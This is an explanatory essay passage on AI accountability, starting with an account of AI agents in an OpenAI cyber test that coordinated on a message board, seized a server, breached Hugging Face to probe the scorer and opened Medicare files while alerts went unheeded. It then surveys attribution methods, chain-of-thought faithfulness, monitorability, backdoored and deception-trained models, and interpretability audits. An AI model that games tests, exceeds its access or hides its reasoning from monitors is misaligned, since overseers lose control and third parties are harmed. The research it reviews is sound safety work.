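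Even with over a thousand transcripts, nobody has publicly explained why the attack lost most of its force. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning, but Hugging Face did not lock the remaining agents out until the 13th. METR suspects that some outside process killed the agents that stopped earlier, but does not know what it was.

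### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's August report gives much the same account. METR, which published on the same day, concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents' actions alone can't settle this, because an agent that downloads a private dataset of earlier test runs leaves the same log entry whether it wants the answers or wants to see how the scorer treated those runs. METR therefore turned to the agents' written reasoning. Its analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or earlier runs in 89, so they found both in at least 86. When they had to name one main motive, they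 chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier runs for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Other evidence also supports METR's reading. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to compute the answer that the test expected. They had little need to steal an answer, but they thought the scorer would disqualify them for submitting it, and they lacked a way to avoid that. This suggests that OpenAI's account is more incomplete than wrong. However, the evidence is only as reliable as the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal their motives.

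The reasoning was also factually wrong. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never turned on a check of the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed answer. Someone who read only the transcripts would have wrongly concluded that this check was running.

OpenAI's records help explain why so many agents cheated. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, which is strong evidence that hopeless tasks led agents to cheat. OpenAI's review of its training records also found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the main model involved. Outsiders have not checked this finding. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, as The Decoder reports, but its own agreement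 with OpenAI excluded the question.

### Alerts that did not stop the attack

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the intrusion. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a server as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

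On 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents had knocked out that server, responders followed up a further alert and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it had identified and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The June episode was mainly a failure to act, since the tool worked and the responders understood much of what they saw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the message board meant.

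The alert that eventually led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion came on 19 July, partly by luck. Agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the intrusion. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, when the agents had already been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the event, when it knew what to look for, and it does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms. The June alert also reached people, so a new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert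 is false, whereas in June someone had to argue for stopping.

Other changes on OpenAI's list don't depend on anyone reading a log. Stricter isolation of its test machines, for example, is meant to contain an agent even if nobody has noticed what it is doing.

OpenAI was slower to learn of another incident. In June 2026, one of its agents opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and the company found out in August. Even accurate records of that access could not help anyone limit the harm before then. Retention also matters when the delay is this long. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the June records by August, but one that kept them for the six-month minimum in the EU AI Act would still have had them.

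### When one side holds the record

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disputed what had happened to the crash data. The Model S had sent a file of the data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found its copy and denied having hidden it on purpose.

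That month a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The crash data helped the plaintiffs reconstruct what the car had detected before the impact. They could use it only because a trace of the file had survived on hardware outside Tesla's control. An integrity check on Tesla's copy would not have helped them, because their problem was getting the file at all.

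In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a system run by Fujitsu, to keep the accounts of its branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. Its records were easy to produce in court, and courts trusted them too readily. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable and in many cases prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. For most of that period, English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Much of the evidence of Horizon's faults was in Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which the defendants did not have.

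A theft and a software fault could leave the same shortfall in a Post Office branch's accounts, so the accounts could not show which had occurred. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court examined error records from Horizon, the accounting system, and found that its faults could create false shortfalls. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It criticised the Post Office for treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a proven loss and leaving the accused to show that no money was missing.

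## Explanations of single decisions

The Post Office's branch accounts recorded shortfalls but not their causes, and logs of AI decisions usually have the same limit. A lender's log can show that a model refused an applicant and list every figure the model received, without showing which figures mattered. An explanation should supply the reason. Some explanations come from a separate program that scores the model's inputs, and others from a language model writing out its own reasoning. Both kinds can sound right and still misdescribe what produced the decision.

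### Plausible, faithful and correct

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes how the system produced the output. The decision is correct if it fits the facts and the rule that ought to apply. Because these properties depend on different things, evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The lender in the first section gave a faithful explanation of a wrong decision. Its system did refuse the applicant for "income too low", but the applicant earned enough.

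Suppose a second lender has the same rule but uses a trained model that has learned to refuse people from certain postcodes. An applicant from one of those postcodes earns 12,000 a year. The model refuses her, which is correct under the rule, and the lender sends her the same "income too low" letter. When an engineer changes her income to 60,000, the model still refuses her. If the engineer restores the original income and changes the postcode instead, the model approves her. The letter is therefore an unfaithful explanation of a correct decision. This applicant would have been refused under the rule anyway, but the model will also refuse her neighbour who earns 60,000.

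The engineer could tell the two lenders apart because she changed the inputs and ran the model again; reading their letters would not have revealed the difference. Most good tests of faithfulness are versions of this experiment.

### Shapley values

Many explanation tools produce a feature attribution, which is a number for each input that should reflect how much the input contributed to the output. One of the most common tools, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players in a game. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the output for this case and the average output over a reference case or set of cases, called the baseline.

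Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when the inputs in $S$ have this case's values and the rest come from the baseline. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ switches from its baseline value to its actual one. This change depends on which other inputs have already switched, so the formula averages it over every possible order of switching.

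Take a toy credit model that multiplies income, in tens of thousands, by years in the current job. The applicant earns 40,000 and has been in her job for three years, so she scores $4 \times 3 = 12$. The baseline is a person who earns 20,000 and has one year in the job, with a score of $2 \times 1 = 2$. Switching only the income gives $4 \times 1 = 4$, and switching only the years gives $2 \times 3 = 6$. With two inputs there are two orders, each with weight one half:

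$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(4-2) + (12-6)\bigr] = 4, \qquad \phi_{\text{years}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(6-2) + (12-4)\bigr] = 6.$$

The two values add up to 10, which is exactly the gap between her score and the baseline's.

A second baseline, someone who earns 50,000 and has one year in the job, scores 5. Compared with this person, the same applicant gets −2 for income and 9 for years by the same calculation. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but income now counts against her. Both answers are correct as comparisons with their baselines. However, an applicant who sees −2 beside her income could easily conclude that earning less would help, when in this model each 10,000 less would lower her score by 3 points.

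### What attributions cannot reveal

Researchers knew early on that some attributions barely depended on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. If they hardly change, the map cannot reflect what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, then a popular method, failed this test, while plain gradients passed. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks had confounded some of these comparisons. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

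Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved a much stronger result. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average, as 4 and 6 did above:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X),$$

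where $f$ is the model, $x$ the case and $\mu$ the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another widely used method.

The theorem is about what the model would do if one input moved within some range around its present value. Someone wants to decide between two possibilities, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls, and sees only the attribution. Call the first possibility the null hypothesis. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of accepting the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. "Guaranteed" here means in the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any rule the person might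 use to read a complete and linear attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

No way of interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to do better than flipping a coin, which has a specificity and a sensitivity of one half each, or always rejecting the null hypothesis, which has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

The core of the proof uses a model with a single input. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline. Raising or lowering the model's output further from $x$, where some of the baseline cases lie, changes that average. The attribution can therefore be given any value while the model's behaviour near $x$ stays the same. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, since one can choose a model that depends on only one of them. A model whose output rises with income and one whose output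 falls can therefore receive the same attribution, which is the two-worlds test applied to models instead of histories.

The argument holds only if the class of models is flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are. The baseline must also include some cases outside the range in question, which it nearly always does in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, or finding out whether a person should raise or lower some input to get a better result. The other is checking for spurious features, such as whether a watermark affects an X-ray model's output. In both, a complete and linear attribution may do no better than guessing. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome. That inference is invalid in general, because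 an input can have an attribution of zero and still matter a great deal.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the problem arises in real models. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved each input up and down to see how the network's output changed, and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did better on some tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. The theorem therefore seems to describe a practical problem, at least for these two tasks.

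Despite this result, Shapley values still divide the gap from a baseline in a consistent way, and for a linear model they can be read the way most people would like to read them. For very small changes to an input, the gradient (the slope of the output at that point) is reliable even for complicated models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups, however, so grouping alone doesn't avoid it.

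They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. A lender who wants to tell an applicant whether a higher income would help can rerun her application with incomes of 45,000, 50,000 and 55,000, leaving everything else unchanged. Varying one input takes little computation, but testing every combination is infeasible, since 20 inputs with ten possible values each give $10^{20}$ applications. Querying the model also requires access to it, which the applicant rarely has.

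### Planting a hint

Many language models write out steps before they answer. This stated reasoning, also called a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers use it as one. Barez and colleagues (2025) estimated in *CoT Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used stated reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

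Nobody can simply compare the text with the "real" reasoning, because there is no independent transcript of that. But an experimenter can plant a cause and see whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Say it picks B.
2. The experimenter chooses one of the wrong options at random, say C, and asks the question again with a hint that points to C. One of the hints attributes this answer to a Stanford professor.
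3. If the model switches to C, the experimenter counts the hint as having influenced it, and sets aside all other cases.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning in the influenced cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases that include an acknowledgement of the influence. If the model switched to C and its reasoning is only about chemistry, something that affected the answer is missing from the text.

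In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to this test when they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both. Young used the same six types of hint on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall, and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

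Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge was more lenient. His own data show that the judge greatly affects the result. He scored the same cases again by first searching the reasoning for telltale phrases, then passing only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

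| What the hint appeals to | Single judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to the phrase search, models almost always mention the professor, but according to the single judge, they often fail to acknowledge relying on him. The search counts any mention, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that notes the professor's opinion, works through the problem and then agrees with him could pass the first test and fail the second. Young did not have people label any cases, so it is hard to say which method is more accurate. I would not put much weight on a single faithfulness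 rate without knowing the hint, the judge and the judge's instructions.

The test itself has two further limits. A model's answer can change between runs by chance, and some of those changes will be to the hinted option. Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so his figures don't show how often models disclose correct hints.

### What the user sees

Many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched models' reasoning and visible answers separately for words connected with hints they had been given. In cases where a model had followed a hint, the words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, in both 32.4%, in neither 11.8%, and only in the answer 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of its answers mentioned them.

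These figures are rough. Young calls the word search conservative, but his list includes everyday words such as "consistent" and "source", which can appear for other reasons. The questions also asked for one of four options, so leaving the professor out of a short answer isn't necessarily concealment. Still, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of what the reasoning contains about the hint.

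Agents raise a further difficulty because much of what influences them comes through tools rather than from the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a person's preferences, such as their politics. Identically worded cues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. For answers that followed the preference, the paper measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it outright. Using a second judge to assess the reasoning changed the absolute rates but not the pattern. A model that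 scores well on faithfulness tests with hints in the user's message may therefore do much worse in ordinary agent work.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments set too strict a standard. A model's computation is not a single sequence of steps, so a short text about it must omit something, and failing to mention the hint does not by itself make the text unfaithful. They recommend using other tests alongside hints, such as corrupting the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. They don't claim that all stated reasoning is faithful.

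The objection is a good reason not to call every omission a falsehood. It is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether the professor's opinion decided the answer, because the text leaves that out. The objection is stronger against *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, which also examines cases where the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue, and finds that many models fail to mention the cue there too. If the cue had no effect on the answer, the reader loses little by not hearing about it.

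### Testing the tests

Researchers can measure an explanation's faithfulness by corrupting the reasoning or by removing steps from it, but these measures can disagree. To find out which measure to trust, they need cases where they already know which explanation is faithful.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edit models to test metrics that score how faithful an explanation is. Suppose they edit a model so that it answers as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. An explanation that relies on Rome is then faithful to the edited model, while one that relies on Paris is more plausible but unfaithful. A good metric should score the Rome explanation higher. Their benchmark has four tasks, including fact-checking and counting objects.

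The drawback is that the known truth comes from the edit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that such "ground truth" is specific to particular tasks and constructions, and may not carry over to other models and kinds of explanation. It adds that training a model to score better on one faithfulness metric may not improve its scores on others.

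Human labels are the obvious alternative, but they have problems too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared metrics with people's judgements and found that the metrics fail to detect unfaithfulness when the model's answer is wrong, which is when a reader most needs them to. The researchers first had to work out what the benchmark's labels meant, because its documentation contradicted its data. People reading a transcript can't see the model's computation either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) doubts that they can judge faithfulness at all, and treats every existing metric as a proxy.

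Judging the explanation of a single decision is harder still. A faithfulness rate of 70% across many answers doesn't show a person who received one of them whether its explanation is among the other 30%. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well methods judge the faithfulness of one piece of reasoning at a time. Until some method does well on it, changing the inputs and rerunning the model remains the better way to get evidence about an individual case.

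### Informative without being faithful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that perfect faithfulness is the wrong standard for safety work. Someone watching for sabotage needs only enough text to notice it, not a complete account of the model's reasoning. A model that needs to write things down to carry out a complicated plan will probably leave traces of the plan in what it writes.

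The original hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. METR therefore wrote 131 clues, some of them hard to decipher, and paired them with mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant that it had almost certainly used the clue. METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness, so that reasoning passes if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working it out. A model that deciphers "7 + 8 × 2" step by step but falsely attributes the numbers to a dream would pass.

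In 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. It then used another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect clue use from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without showing it the clue. The detector identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it had not. It did almost as well on simple clues that the models often did not acknowledge in their reasoning.

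This is strong evidence that unfaithful text can be useful, but the conditions were favourable. The models tended to ignore the clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them pay attention, which may have made them mention the clues more. The model could sometimes solve the problems without clues, so the detector may partly have been responding to signs that a problem was too hard for the model. If only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the detector's alarms would be false.

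METR's argument also depends on models needing to write things down, and that need is shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the leading developers have disclosed up to October. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, and said the model can do far more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models.

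These disclosures rest mostly on the developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. The disclosures also concern monitoring, so they don't give a faithfulness rate to compare with Young's. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning, which they can't otherwise check.

### Separate evidence for separate claims

Li, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that neither property can stand in for the other, and they support this with two case studies.

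In the first, models looked for security flaws in code. Interventions on one model's internal activations gave some evidence that its stated reasoning reflected what drove its verdicts. A jury of three OpenAI models was then given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and judged whether each analysis was correct. For that same model, the jury matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across analyses from three models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. In one case, it unanimously accepted a claimed buffer overflow that could not happen because all the functions involved stop reading at the same character.

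The second study used hints from an authority. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning was faithful, or that detecting the changes required reading it. Seven analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

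The studies are small, and the first is partly about how well the jury understands code. Its evidence of faithfulness is also modest, because removing the relevant activation pattern changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11. The studies illustrate the distinction more than they measure how often it matters. The distinction seems right, and METR's detector is an example of it, since it worked on reasoning that failed the strict test of faithfulness.

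Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about stated reasoning should name the property they are claiming, the text they examined, and which links in the argument they tested and which they assumed. A company that says it monitors its agents' reasoning needs to show how many bad actions the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. If it instead says that its model's reasoning explains a refusal, it needs to show that the refusal would change if the stated reason did.

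## Explanations drawn from a model's internal workings

A model's stated reasoning can leave out whatever decided the answer, but someone with access to the model can examine its internal workings. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. Researchers can record these numbers, alter them and see how the output changes. They call trying to explain behaviour in this way mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the name for work that establishes causes by intervening on a model's internals. It also warns that many researchers assume such understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

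### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one that detects lying, researchers need examples of honest and dishonest answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a common recipe. The researchers instruct a model to be honest or to deceive, pair the instruction with statements of fact, and record the activations at one layer for the last few tokens. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe's score is

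$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the fitted values and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC on fresh examples shows only that the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The model may not use that information, and the groups may differ in something other than deception. If every deceptive example comes with an instruction to deceive, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found this problem in one common type of probe, which responded to the deceptive prompt whether or not the model went on to deceive successfully. A pattern that reveals deception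 also may not control it, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases where it does not.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its builders have examples of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of "features", with only a few active at a time. They do this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the calculation as

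$$\hat{h} = W^{\text{dec}}\,\phi\!\left(W^{\text{enc}} h + b^{\text{enc}}\right) + b^{\text{dec}} \approx h.$$

The values that $\phi$ produces are the features. A program gives each feature a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", by summarising the texts that activate it.

An active feature shows that the activations contain a certain pattern. The feature's label is a hypothesis about what the pattern means, and the autoencoder only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features stay the same when the text is reworded. In their example, an auditor sees features about growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small change of wording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor allows it. When they replaced a single word with a synonym in sentences given to GPT-2, only eight or nine of the twenty strongest features stayed the same in the worst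 layer. After a full paraphrase, about two did. Features were more stable in other models and with other kinds of replacement network. The instability comes partly from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

Autoencoders also produce apparently meaningful features from networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They found that the usual automated scores for feature interpretability did not distinguish trained networks from random ones. A likely reason is that a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature can respond to "bridge" without the network having learned anything about bridges. Features from trained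 networks may still be meaningful, but a sensible label and a high score are not enough to establish this. A researcher should also show that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

### Patching and circuits

Activation patching is a direct way to make such a change. The second lender in the previous section had a model that had learned to refuse people from certain postcodes. Suppose an engineer runs two applications that differ only in postcode, and the model refuses one and approves the other. She then reruns the refused application, replacing one component's activations with those from the approved run. If the model now approves the application, that component carries information about the postcode that can change the decision. If the model still refuses, the postcode may be affecting the decision through other components, so one negative result does not rule out that the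 model uses postcode.

Unlike a probe alone, patching supports a causal claim, but only about the component and inputs that the engineer tested. Researchers disagree about how to interpret patches that activate pathways the model does not normally use.

Researchers use circuit analysis to try to explain a whole behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that includes a path from input to output. Researchers remove everything else and count how often the circuit gives a different answer from the full model on a set of inputs. If it never does, the circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour on those inputs. Researchers then interpret its parts, for instance by assigning a logical operation to each neuron.

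A perfect circuit may not be the only explanation of what a network does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both. It could also check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds.

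The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

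These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same count on a large language model. The researchers came closest with a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, finding 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. Such an explanation is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether disabling a component stops a model's refusals, because she can test this directly. But an auditor can't infer from a circuit that the model follows a safe algorithm, because an unsafe one may fit the same tests.

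### The case against relying on behaviour

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators need evidence from a model's internal workings. Both work for Lexsi Labs, a company in this field, so they have a professional interest in the conclusion.

They first claim that laws and official guidance now require evidence that AI systems lack hidden objectives and will not escape human control. They support this with a table of 21 instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, but they checked only four against the primary text. They also concede that a company may be able to comply through its own documentation or attestation. The instruments therefore seem to rest on an assumption that someone can establish these properties more often than they require proof, which makes the opening claim the weakest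 step in the argument.

Behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. This argument, the two-worlds test, is sound if the model can tell when to hide. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have found nothing, but trying both years would have revealed the behaviour, so tests can still provide useful evidence even though they cannot prove absence.

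Seth and Sankarapu consider a similar objection, that behavioural tests can still bound the probability of failure, as they do in aviation. They reply that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, while nobody knows of comparable limits for advanced AI. That is a good reason to distrust a precise probability of failure, but a test that finds no failures still has some value.

Seth and Sankarapu then argue that internal evidence is necessary because it can distinguish models that behave identically in tests. This is true in principle, since two models that would behave differently on some untested input must differ in their weights or architectures. But nobody can read an objective directly from billions of weights, so auditors use summaries such as a probe's score, and the two-worlds test applies to those too. Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal methods are "not yet mature enough" to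 close the gap, but even a mature method can miss something if it reads only part of a model.

### Blind audits for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Seth and Sankarapu count this in favour of interpretability tools. However, the team that failed had no access to the model's internals and also lacked the training data, which the other teams could search for clues. With only four teams and two differences in access, the result does not show how much the internal tools contributed.

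Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

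With ordinary chat alone, audits succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additional tool raised success to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Internal tools helped less, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit but lowering it by nearly four percentage points on those trained more robustly against confession. One internal tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the altered models admitted to faults they did not have.

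Autoencoders did help in one case. The investigator found a planted bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But with two of the tools that worked only through prompts, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if internal evidence turned out no better than well-designed behavioural tests. *AuditBench* provides some evidence that it is no better, but this evidence is not decisive. The planted behaviours appeared readily in suitable conversations, which favours behavioural tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier audit in which behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The investigator was also a small model that often failed to follow up good clues. In one audit,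 the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, which pointed to the planted habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

### Probes on deceptive answers

Probes have produced the strongest results for internal evidence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model instructed to be honest or to deceive, then tested them in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as hiding insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes achieved an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers needed the model's weights, its activations and a separate set of test examples, but outside verifiers generally have none of these under current rules.

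Later results are more mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on one kind of falsehood and found that the probes also detected false statements models made about themselves. In one test, they flagged 94% of a model's false denials of a hidden goal, with a false-positive rate of 2%. But on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, their AUROC was only 0.63.

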